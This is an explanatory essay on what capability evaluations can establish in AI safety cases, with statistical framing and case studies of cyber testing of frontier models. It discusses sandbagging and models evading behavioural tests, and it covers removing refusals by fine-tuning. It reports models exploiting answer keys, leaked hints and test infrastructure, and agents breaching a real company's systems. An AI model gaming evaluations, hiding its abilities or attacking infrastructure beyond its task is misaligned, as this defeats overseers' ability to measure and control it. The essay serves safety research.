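# What evaluation results can establish about dangerous AI capabilities in safety cases

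## What does a safety case need to know about a dangerous capability?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Their published safety policies call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before release and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The policies also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has to argue from its test scores that release is acceptably safe. Other industries call this kind of argument a safety case.

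A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the aviation, rail and car industries use it too. Two papers applied it to AI in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sorted the arguments a developer could make, and *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, described what the document would contain. A safety case's scope specifies the system, who can access it and how. Its objectives define "safe enough"; Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The arguments and evidence then have to show that the system meets the objectives. A reviewer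 assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is usually laid out as a tree. The top level is a broad claim that nobody could check directly, for instance that a model gives no real help to cyberattackers. The bottom level consists of narrow claims that a test result can support, for instance that the model scored no higher than a trainee on a set of hacking exercises. Arguments connect the levels. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which works through a full example for cyberattacks, relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as in arguing that the model poses no cyber risk because it poses none along each of the listed routes to harm. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, as in arguing that the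 model is poor at finding software flaws because it fails a set of exercises in finding them.

Each step depends on a side-claim. The decomposition holds only if the list of routes is complete, and the substitution holds only if the exercises and test conditions resemble real attacks. A defeater is a specific doubt that would invalidate a step if it were true, and Goemans and colleagues want developers to write the defeaters into the case. Most of the difficulty with capability evidence is in the substitution step, which uses a score on a safe exercise as a proxy for an ability that nobody can safely observe.

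### Why the early cases rest on inability

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four groups and illustrate them with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers. An inability argument in a safety case is the argument that a model could not cause the harm even if nothing stopped it from trying.

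In the standard inability argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists the ways users or the model itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks that testers can run safely, chosen so that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out the listed plans. The model fails these tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) to succeed at them. The argument also depends on three other premises: that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the real attackers.

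Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to rely on inability arguments, mostly because companies were already measuring dangerous capabilities. Their system cards for new models arguably made inability arguments without calling them that. The other three kinds of argument had no well-established methods. But both 2024 papers also noted that inability arguments would eventually stop working. Clymer and colleagues rate capability evaluations as practical and potentially strong evidence, but evidence that scales badly to more capable systems, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

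Cybersecurity has reached that point or is close to it. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the company's term for a very high level of danger, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accordingly describes safety cases as a new company process and emphasizes layers of protection, such as sealed-off computing environments and monitoring. The measurement problem remains, because a control argument still claims that users and models are unable to get around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues give it the same structure as an inability argument.

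Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to the whole approach. They write that AI safety cases present a system as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. That is a fair description of an inability argument. But a model developer has fewer alternatives to testing, because nobody specifies a language model's abilities in advance the way an engineer specifies a turbine blade. The developer has to test the model to find out what training produced. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon match those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

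### The quantity to estimate

Dangerous capability here means the best success rate that a stated actor with stated resources could get from the model on a task that leads to severe harm. In symbols, for an actor *a* with resources *r* and a harmful task *T*:

C(a, r, T) = the maximum, over every strategy *s* open to *a* with *r*, of the probability that *s* succeeds at *T*

A strategy covers everything about how the actor uses the model, including the prompts, the software tools around it, any fine-tuning, and the number of attempts. The word "could" matters because the maximum includes strategies that no tester has thought of. The actor can also be the model itself, if the concern is that it pursues aims of its own.

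One route to harm that Goemans and colleagues describe is a person without technical training using a model to find and exploit a flaw in the systems of critical national infrastructure. The figures that follow are invented. With only a chat window, this person has to copy commands by hand and cannot tell why one fails, so the best success rate might be 1%. With an agent program that lets the model run code and read the error messages itself, the rate might be 5% per attempt. If the person has money for 50 attempts, the attempts are independent, and the target does not react to the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the company that hosts the model spots the pattern and closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to about 14%. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone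 can run a copy without an account, and the chance is about 92% again. All these figures would be different for an experienced intruder, partly because such a person often succeeds without any model. The share of success that access to the model causes is a separate quantity, called uplift.

The same set of weights has thus scored anywhere from 1% to 92%. A model's cyber capability has no single value until someone specifies the actor, the tools, the budget and the safeguards. An inability argument assumes the strictest condition, that there are no safeguards.

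Published safety cases leave some of these details unspecified. Google DeepMind has published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing it for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praise it as unusually explicit, but they could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. These gaps matter because a decision-maker can infer very little about a model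 with tools inside Google Search from an upper limit on *C* for the same model without tools, used by a few dozen researchers.

### Able, willing, and observed to do it

Capability is easy to confuse with propensity and observed performance. Propensity is how likely a model is to do something it is able to do. Observed performance is what the model did in a particular test. It depends on capability, propensity, and anything else that affects the score, such as a small computing budget or test answers that leaked into the training data.

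Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers ask a model 100 times for a program that exploits a known software flaw, and it refuses every time, so it scores zero. The testers then fine-tune a copy so that it no longer refuses, ask again, and get a working program 40 times. For anyone able to do the same fine-tuning, the model could already write the program at least 40% of the time, and the zero measured its propensity to comply. Someone who has just a chat window can get the program only if some wording gets past the refusal, and 100 plain requests are poor evidence about whether such wording exists.

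*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, scores knowledge, defence and harm separately. The knowledge score is an estimate of ability based on a bank of questions, the defence score is a grade for how well the model withstands several rounds of adversarial conversation, and the harm score is a grade for the answers it does give. The scores use different units, and none of them determines the others. A model may know hazardous facts and refuse to share them, or refuse nearly every request and give usable help on the few it answers.

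The safety case literature does not always separate what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) illustrates arguments from a model's intrinsic limits with the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies it. It lists training the model to refuse alongside that claim. Refusal training cannot support the claim, because a modification could remove the refusals. Even safeguards built to survive such tampering are relatively brittle, according to research cited in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, refusals are evidence of trustworthiness.

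*The Safety Gap Toolkit* multiplies the two quantities, a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions and its ability on harmless ones, and calls the product "effective dangerous capabilities". It warns that this is only a proxy and may be too high if the model is worse at the dangerous questions. The product is a sensible summary of how often a direct request would get a correct answer, but it is not the *C* of an inability argument, because a determined actor will try more than direct requests.

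### What the tests deliver

No test returns *C*. Developers and outside evaluators have seven main kinds of result to work from:

- Question-and-answer benchmarks give the share of questions that a model gets right, for example about laboratory methods or software flaws.
- Agent tasks hand the model a set of tools in a closed environment and count how often it reaches a goal, such as retrieving a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable computer.
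- A time horizon converts many agent results into one length of time: how long a task takes a skilled person at the point where the model succeeds half the time.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model and report what they obtained, often as a judgement with no success rate attached.
- Trials with people compare participants who have access to the model with others who do not, and so estimate uplift.
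- Aggregate indices combine the scores from many benchmarks into one number for general capability.
- Some developers also test a version of the model from which they have removed the refusals, so that a low score can no longer come from unwillingness to answer.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, observes that companies often define their risk thresholds in terms of evaluation results. It also warns that benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world. This flaw is hard to tolerate in an inability argument because the errors mostly run in one direction.

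Let *p* be the best success rate among the strategies that the testers tried. *C* is by definition the highest success rate among all the strategies open to the actor, so *C* is at least *p* if the testers used nothing that the actor lacks. Then *C* = *p* + *g*, where *g* is the gap between the best that the testers managed and the best that the actor could manage. A high *p* is enough to show that the capability is dangerous, at least on the task tested. To justify release on grounds of inability, a safety case must show that *p* + *g* is below the threshold. The tests estimate only *p*, so a low score by itself doesn't show how large *g* is. The estimate of *p* is also limited, because it comes from a proxy task and has limited resolution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a clean benchmark result is evidence only against harm rates above a level that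 a laboratory can calculate.

Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability by letting it succeed at an array of proxy tasks, but failure at them may mean only that nobody found the right prompt, or that the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case reached a similar conclusion about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks as designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth where it would matter in deployment.

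A developer can reduce *g* or allow for it. The main way to reduce it is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the proxy task, though Clymer and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind this method are poorly understood. To allow for it, they propose a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the model fails even much easier versions of the task. Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar buffer, which covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training, before the developer has to write a new case. The margin for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is so wide that nobody needs to estimate *g*, but if a model already solves the easier versions of the task, the decision to release it depends on that estimate.

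## When does a test score determine the capability behind it?

Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of *p*, the success rate of the strategy that the testers used, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about *g*, the gap between *p* and the best success rate the actor could get. For example, a model that succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts has a measured success rate of 20%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Running 10,000 attempts would cut that error to 0.4 points but leave *g* as uncertain as before.

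Statisticians say that a test design identifies a quantity if unlimited data from it would be enough to work out the quantity. Identification fails when two different values of the quantity predict the same data, because then no sample, however large, favours one value over the other. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a model's values rather than its abilities, and describes inference in such cases as impossible "even in the limit of infinite data".

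*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One model shows a behaviour every time in settings that look like a test and never in ordinary use. Another shows it half the time in both settings. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of setting equally gives both models an average of 50%, however many runs it includes. To tell the models apart, testers have to record the results for each setting separately.

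Data and stated assumptions often narrow a quantity to a range, which is called partial identification. Capability evidence usually can't determine a quantity more precisely than this.

### One equation, two unknowns

Let *y* be the success rate on a proxy task over a very large number of runs. Let *c* be the capability, meaning the value of *C* for that task, and let *e* be the share of the attainable success that the test draws out. The share *e* equals 1 if the testers found the actor's best strategy and the model tried its hardest. If the scorer never counts a failure as a success, then

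y = c × e

Suppose *y* is 20%. A model that could succeed every time but shows only a fifth of its ability gets this score, and so does a model that can succeed 20% of the time and shows all of its ability. If *e* is unknown, *c* could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. If the developer can defend the claim that *e* is at least 0.5, *c* is at most 20% divided by 0.5, or 40%. If *e* is at least 0.8, *c* is at most 25%.

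The lower end of the range needs an assumption too, namely that the recorded successes are real. Let *f* be the share of failed runs that the scorer wrongly counts as successes. Then y = ce + f(1 − ce), which rearranges to ce = (y − f)/(1 − f). If *f* could be as high as 10%, the true success rate in the test could be as low as 11%. If *f* could be 20%, every recorded success might be false and the lower bound disappears. For a score of 20%, the ranges for *c* are:

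| Assumption about *e* | No false successes | *f* up to 10% | *f* up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 100% | 11% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| At least 0.5 | 20% to 40% | 11% to 40% | 0% to 40% |
| At least 0.8 | 20% to 25% | 11% to 25% | 0% to 25% |

A developer can also work backwards from the threshold to find the value of *e* at which the safety conclusion fails. Duarte (2026) does something similar for social science in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, computing how the range for a causal effect widens as an assumption fails for more of the population, and reporting the point at which the data no longer settle whether the effect is positive or negative. If the capability threshold is 50% and the model scores 20%, it stays below the threshold as long as *e* is above 0.4. If it scores 2%, *e* only has to be above 0.04. Given a figure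 like 0.4, a reviewer can argue about whether the testers drew out that much, which is hard to do with a general assurance that they tried hard.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, describe a closely related model from psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities. In that model, a person who has all the skills a question requires may still slip, and a person who lacks them may still guess right. Human tests usually treat such errors as random, so averaging removes them. Jo and Wilson argue that a language model's errors are often systematic because they depend on the question's wording, the settings and the surrounding context. They add that a benchmark normally has one wording per question. They can recover the ability behind the score only by assuming that the effects of natural rewordings average out to zero.

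### The causes of a score

The share *e* combines several causes, which are easier to see in a graph with arrows pointing at the score. Capability affects the score only through an attempt. Refusal, effort and budget each have an arrow because the model has to agree to the task, try to do it, and have enough time, tokens and tools. Leaked answers and the scoring rule have arrows that bypass capability, since a model can repeat an answer it has seen and the rule may reward the wrong thing.

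Some of the causes also affect each other. Refusal depends on how dangerous a task looks, so *e* may be lowest on the tasks that matter most. Capability can also affect the score in an unintended way. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was answering BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Its high score reflected research ability, but not in the way the test was designed to measure it.

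The scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools, can also affect the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from a faulty data service. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5, while a script containing no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold did the hard parts, including retrying after faults and removing duplicates. The scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, and gave an invented set of records the same mark as the correct set.

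Zhang and colleagues then varied both flaws on seven models. Repairing the scorer alone left every model tied, because the scaffold was still making the decisions. The models also tied under the old scorer. Their scores clearly differed only when the model had to make the decisions and the scorer compared its records with the true ones. Under those conditions, scores in a larger comparison of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. This benchmark was an extreme case, but the scaffold also matters in better tests. On τ-bench, an established agent benchmark with a sound scorer, switching among four scaffolds changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and altered the ranking of models.

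### Design moves

The simplest approach is to hold a factor fixed, for instance by giving every model the same budget. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the scores then apply only to that budget.

Varying one factor while holding the rest fixed shows how much that factor affects the score. *LeakScale* (2026) does this with leaked answers. Finding a test question in the training data proves exposure but doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score, so the method controls the exposure and measures the change. The score also depends on how refusals are counted. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that scoring a refusal as zero describes the model as deployed, while leaving refusals out describes the model when it complies. An inability argument needs the second figure, but that figure can also mislead if the model mostly refuses the hardest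 tasks.

Crossing factors, which means running every combination of them, is worth the extra runs when the effect of one factor depends on another. This was the case in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which crossed six models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks in 60,112 observations. The scaffold had very little effect on average. The part of its effect that varied by benchmark was about three times as large, though still only 1.5% of the total variation. Anyone who had tried the scaffolds on a single benchmark could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that if testers run each combination only once, they can't distinguish an effect specific to one combination from random variation between runs.

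Controls check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A negative control changes something that should make no difference. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tells coding agents how many tokens they have left, and tells a control group only that the system has recorded a log entry, which is of no practical use. If the control group changed its behaviour too, the cause would be the interruption and not the information about the budget. A positive control is a model that testers already know has the capability. If that model also fails the test, a low score from another model is no evidence of inability.

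### A two-by-two example

The following figures are invented and leave out sampling error. Testers ask a model to break into a set of practice servers. They test the released version and a copy fine-tuned not to refuse, each with a small computing budget and a large one.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on | 2% | 4% |
| Refusals removed | 15% | 45% |

Removing the refusals alone raises the score from 2% to 15%, and enlarging the budget alone raises it from 2% to 4%. Testers who changed one factor at a time would expect about 17% from doing both. Doing both actually raises it to 45%, because a larger budget helps little when the model refuses at the start.

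If the successes are genuine, the best cell shows that *c* is at least 45% for an actor who can remove the refusals and pay for the large budget. For someone who has only the hosted model with its refusals on, the lower bound is 4%.

Anyone who can do what the testers did might get the model to score above 45%. The score tripled when the budget grew, so a larger budget might well raise it again. The testers also tried only one set of tools, and the fine-tuning that removed the refusals may have damaged some of the model's skill. If the testers can defend an *e* of at least 0.8 in that cell, *c* is at most 56%, but if they can defend only 0.5, the limit is 90%. Nothing in the table favours 0.8 over 0.5, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as a positive control.

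### Checking a design before any model runs

*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that can find some of these problems without running a model. The designer lists the ways a model might behave, called policies, and writes down the result each policy would produce in every cell of the design. The design identifies the property of interest if and only if any two policies that differ in the property produce different results in at least one cell. If two such policies produce the same results in every cell, more data from the same design cannot distinguish them, and the designer has to add a different kind of observation.

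For the two-by-two example, the list might contain a model that lacks the ability, one that has it but refuses, one that has it but runs out of budget, and one that has it but deliberately fails in all conditions. All four score low with refusals on and a small budget. With refusals removed and a large budget, the refusing model and the one that ran out of budget score higher than the incapable model, and the other cells show whether refusals or the budget had lowered their scores. The incapable model and the one that deliberately fails score low in all four cells, so evidence of sandbagging has to come from a different kind of test.

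Luo and colleagues used logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown" to test whether a model changes its answer when an edit changes the correct answer, and keeps it when an edit is irrelevant. Each problem came in an original version and two edited ones. With six ways of labelling the options and two ways of reading off the model's choice, the full design had 36 cells. They defined seven policies, one ideal and six flawed, such as always sticking to the original answer. All seven looked the same on the original problems alone, but the full design separated every one of them. Two well-chosen cells were enough to separate the ideal policy from the other six, so a sound design need not be large. Two real models answered 62% of the original problems correctly, but gave the right answer both before and after the edits only 32% of the time.

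The guarantee covers only the policies on the list, which seriously limits its use in a safety case because the worrying explanation may be one that nobody wrote down. The experiments also used two small models on artificial problems, and the relevant edits differed from the irrelevant ones in length and wording as well as in meaning. Luo and colleagues say they have not shown that the results carry over to natural tasks.

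Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, study the narrower question of how many changes to the input a tester must make to learn what a model is using. Their models estimate a droplet's speed from a video of it falling past a ruler. If the tester relabels the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the distance, a model that uses the ruler should report twice the speed. If the reported speed doesn't change, the model may be tracking the droplet and ignoring the ruler, or it may be ignoring the whole video and giving a stock answer. Relabelling the ruler more drastically can't distinguish these two explanations, because the reported speed would stay the same under either one.

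The general result concerns models whose output is a product of powers of their inputs:

output = k × v₁^θ₁ × v₂^θ₂ × … × vₙ^θₙ

Each exponent θ measures how strongly the output depends on one input, and an exponent of zero means the model doesn't use that input. Taking logarithms turns each change of input into one linear equation in the exponents. With *n* inputs there are *n* exponents to find, so the tester needs at least *n* independent changes. The droplet task has three inputs: the distance the droplet moves in the image, the scale of the ruler and the frame rate. Khanbayov and colleagues therefore relabel the ruler, resize the image together with the ruler, and change the stated frame rate.

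They also calculate the score a model could get without looking at the ruler. The test uses three ruler scales equally often, so a fixed answer can be right at most a third of the time. The three models they tested did far worse, with one correct reading between them in 726 scored attempts, because their stock answers matched none of the scales. The same models scored exactly one third when told to ignore the video and always give one particular value.

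The mathematics has a narrow scope. The only model that went through all three changes did not behave like a product of powers, because two relabellings of the ruler gave exponents of +0.33 and −0.31 for the same input. The experiment used 27 clips from a single recording session. A positive control, which gave the models the ruler's scale in writing, also failed to produce the expected responses, so we don't yet know whether the design would detect a model that uses the scale. The paper also studies how models use inputs, not dangerous skills. Its practical lesson still applies to capability tests. If a score stays flat as the budget grows, the model may have reached its limit or may be refusing from the start, and increasing the budget further will not distinguish the two.

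### Can a test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that behavioural tests can set lower bounds on a capability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory flaw) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. The original test therefore had an *e* of at most 0.07 for an actor with one attempt and 0.05 for an actor with several.

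*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. A model that can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can could, in principle, answer as though it could tell apart only those pairs. No behavioural test can expose a strong model that imitates a weaker one exactly, so a safety case that infers the absence of an ability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperates. The proof shows that such an imitation exists, but not that any actual model could find it or carry it out. It also treats a model as a fixed function with no memory between questions, and its bounds concern the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient.

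*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) responds to Barnett and Thiergart by recommending that policymakers treat test results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. This is sensible, but any margin assumes a minimum value of *e*. A developer who multiplies every score by ten assumes that *e* is at least 0.1. For GPT-4 Turbo, that would have given a limit of 50%, but the model turned out to be capable of 71% in one attempt.

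A better reply is to explain why the testers' best result should exceed the actor's. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept an upper bound if the test conditions make the dangerous result at least as likely as it would be in deployment. Testers can arrange this to some extent by using a model without refusals, fine-tuning it for the task and allowing a larger budget than the actor would have. The bound fails if the test conditions make the dangerous result less likely. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the safety case allows 10%. If recognising the test lowers the model's rate of scheming by 20 points, the rate in deployment is 25%.

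Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse by people if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, which also requires that nobody steals or publishes the weights. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and they judged that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet the condition. The dispute therefore depends largely on the actor. A developer can make a reasonable case for an upper bound on what an amateur could do with a hosted model. That case is much harder to make when the actor is the model itself, since the model might use abilities that no tester has learned to draw out. Fine-tuning helps little there, because people cannot supply training examples of a skill they don't have.

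A lower bound on capability also rests on assumptions. Invented data earned nearly full marks on the trade-records benchmark, so Barnett and Thiergart overstate what a success shows when they write that it "conclusively establishes" a capability. But these assumptions are far easier to check than a claim that *e* is at least 0.8. Testers can read the record of a successful run, see whether the exploit works and repeat the task with fresh material. To check the claim about *e*, they would have to know how well untried strategies would do. They can get only indirect evidence of that, such as how fast the score is still rising as they put in more effort, or how much of a known ability the same team manages to draw out of another model.

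## What does success on a dangerous task show?

If a model breaks into a test network, and does so again after the testers reset everything, then it is able to break into that network. This conclusion doesn't depend on the model's willingness, because refusals and low effort can only make a model look less capable than it is. A repeated success is therefore the most direct evidence of a dangerous capability that a test can provide. It shows that anyone with the same access and tools could get at least this much capability from the model.

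A few successes only loosely constrain the true success rate. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%. An attacker would need hundreds of attempts on average at the low end of that range, and two or three at the high end.

The bound also holds only under the tested conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities, since further fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds might bring out more. But the published cyber results for Astra come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get. They are a lower bound for somebody who has that version, gets past the safeguards or steals the weights, while an ordinary customer might manage less.

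### How a success can mislead

Success on a dangerous task shows that a model can do that task, but not that it will succeed on others. A program that only stored the correct answers to a test would score 100% and fail every new question, yet nobody could tell it from an expert by its test answers. No real language model is a pure look-up table, but a model that saw the solutions during training may behave like one on those questions. A memorised attack can still harm anyone who runs the unpatched software, although the attacker could often have found it in public sources without the model.

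Evaluators usually guard against memorized answers by using material that the model can't have seen. In one benchmark in OpenAI's system card, models have to work out how 19 programs function without their source code. The benchmark's designers wrote the programs privately. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at least once in four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, generates a new secret for each run, and the model has to retrieve it from the target.

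The test environment can also leak hints about the answers. In a protein-binding test, models had to judge which of five candidate molecules would bind to a target, without being told how many would bind. Some intermediate versions of OpenAI's models inferred that exactly one would, because a variable in the environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and it was one reason the company retired the test.

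A model can also cheat by getting a good score without doing the task. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to check that a successful attack exploited the intended flaw and took no shortcut. This check matters because agents running ExploitGym once compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that the company built afterwards from the benchmark's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't show that the agents can do the assigned task, but it is good evidence of a dangerous capability because they got into a real company's systems.

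Some test targets are easier than any that a real attacker would meet. When a test designer plants a flaw, a way in is certain to exist, and the designer has usually chosen one that a competent person could find. If nobody is watching the network, a clumsy attack can also succeed despite setting off alarms. Success in these conditions shows that the model can attack weak targets, which may be harmful enough, but is little evidence that it can attack strong ones.

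Human help changes whose ability the test measures. If an expert points the model to a promising part of the code, or stops it from spending a day on a dead end, the test measures what the expert and the model can do together. A success is then a lower bound on what a similar expert could achieve with the model, but not on what a novice could achieve with it or what the model could do alone.

### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

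OpenAI's assessment of Astra in August 2026 ran into several of these problems. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (strongly protected) critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

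On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It cited internal evaluations from the preceding days and expert opinion, but gave no scores. The announcement established only that the evidence for inability had become too weak to rely on. OpenAI continued testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

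The company's later account starts with ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the fix, and has to build a working attack. Scoring uses the best results across five attempts, which is sensible for measuring capability because an attacker can also try several times. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the benchmark had become too easy to measure the model's limit. The score also provides little direct evidence about the Critical conditions, because the model was told where each flaw was and the target was only one component of a browser.

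OpenAI then had to consider whether Astra was remembering solutions. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to take control of the program. The attack worked, so the grader correctly recorded that the model had run its own code on the target. But the run didn't show that Astra could develop an attack from an unfamiliar flaw, which the task was meant to test. OpenAI concluded that contamination may have inflated the scores but did not estimate by how much.

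To deal with this, the company built a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Memorised solutions to these flaws can't explain that result. Memory is an even less likely explanation for two other flaws that Astra found and used during the tests, because nobody had reported them before. Astra may well have learned the general techniques from its training data, but applying them to new software is still a skill, as it is for a person who learns them from books. The replacement set's remaining weakness was that every task concerned the same engine.

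The expert-led tests matched the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel (the core that controls the computer), without planting any flaws in either. Astra also had standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

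Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the tested copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Their request gave the model a little direction but no technical help. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

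OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, the first of its models to reach that level. The expert-led tests are the strongest published evidence because they combined unknown flaws, real products, strong protections and almost no human involvement. The threshold specifies "many" targets, but these tests covered one browser and one operating system, so they do not establish how many other hardened systems Astra could defeat.

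Results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, bear on exactly this point. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a benchmark of 226 challenges that use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rates by predicted difficulty were:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
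| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Most of the medium and hard challenges went unsolved, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case study, Astra took over part of a common browser, but a layer of protection that would normally have contained the damage had been switched off for the test. The difficulty labels are rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

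These failures weaken the claim that Astra can defeat "many hardened real-world critical systems". They don't disprove OpenAI's successes, because the targets were different and Irregular allowed no access to the public internet. The evidence still firmly supports the narrower claim that Astra can sometimes break strong protections unaided. OpenAI didn't need to be certain before acting, because a developer can designate a model as a precaution.

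### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges to measure whether a model can string many steps together into a complete attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later saved version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs in May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

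The exact 95% intervals for the success rate are about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. The earlier version's lower limit, 7%, is the success rate at which three or more successes in ten runs would happen only 2.5% of the time. The calculation treats the runs as independent and equally likely to succeed. Since the intervals overlap so much, the two counts are weak evidence that the newer version was better. If both versions had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The evidence that each version could complete the attack is much stronger, because each did so several times.

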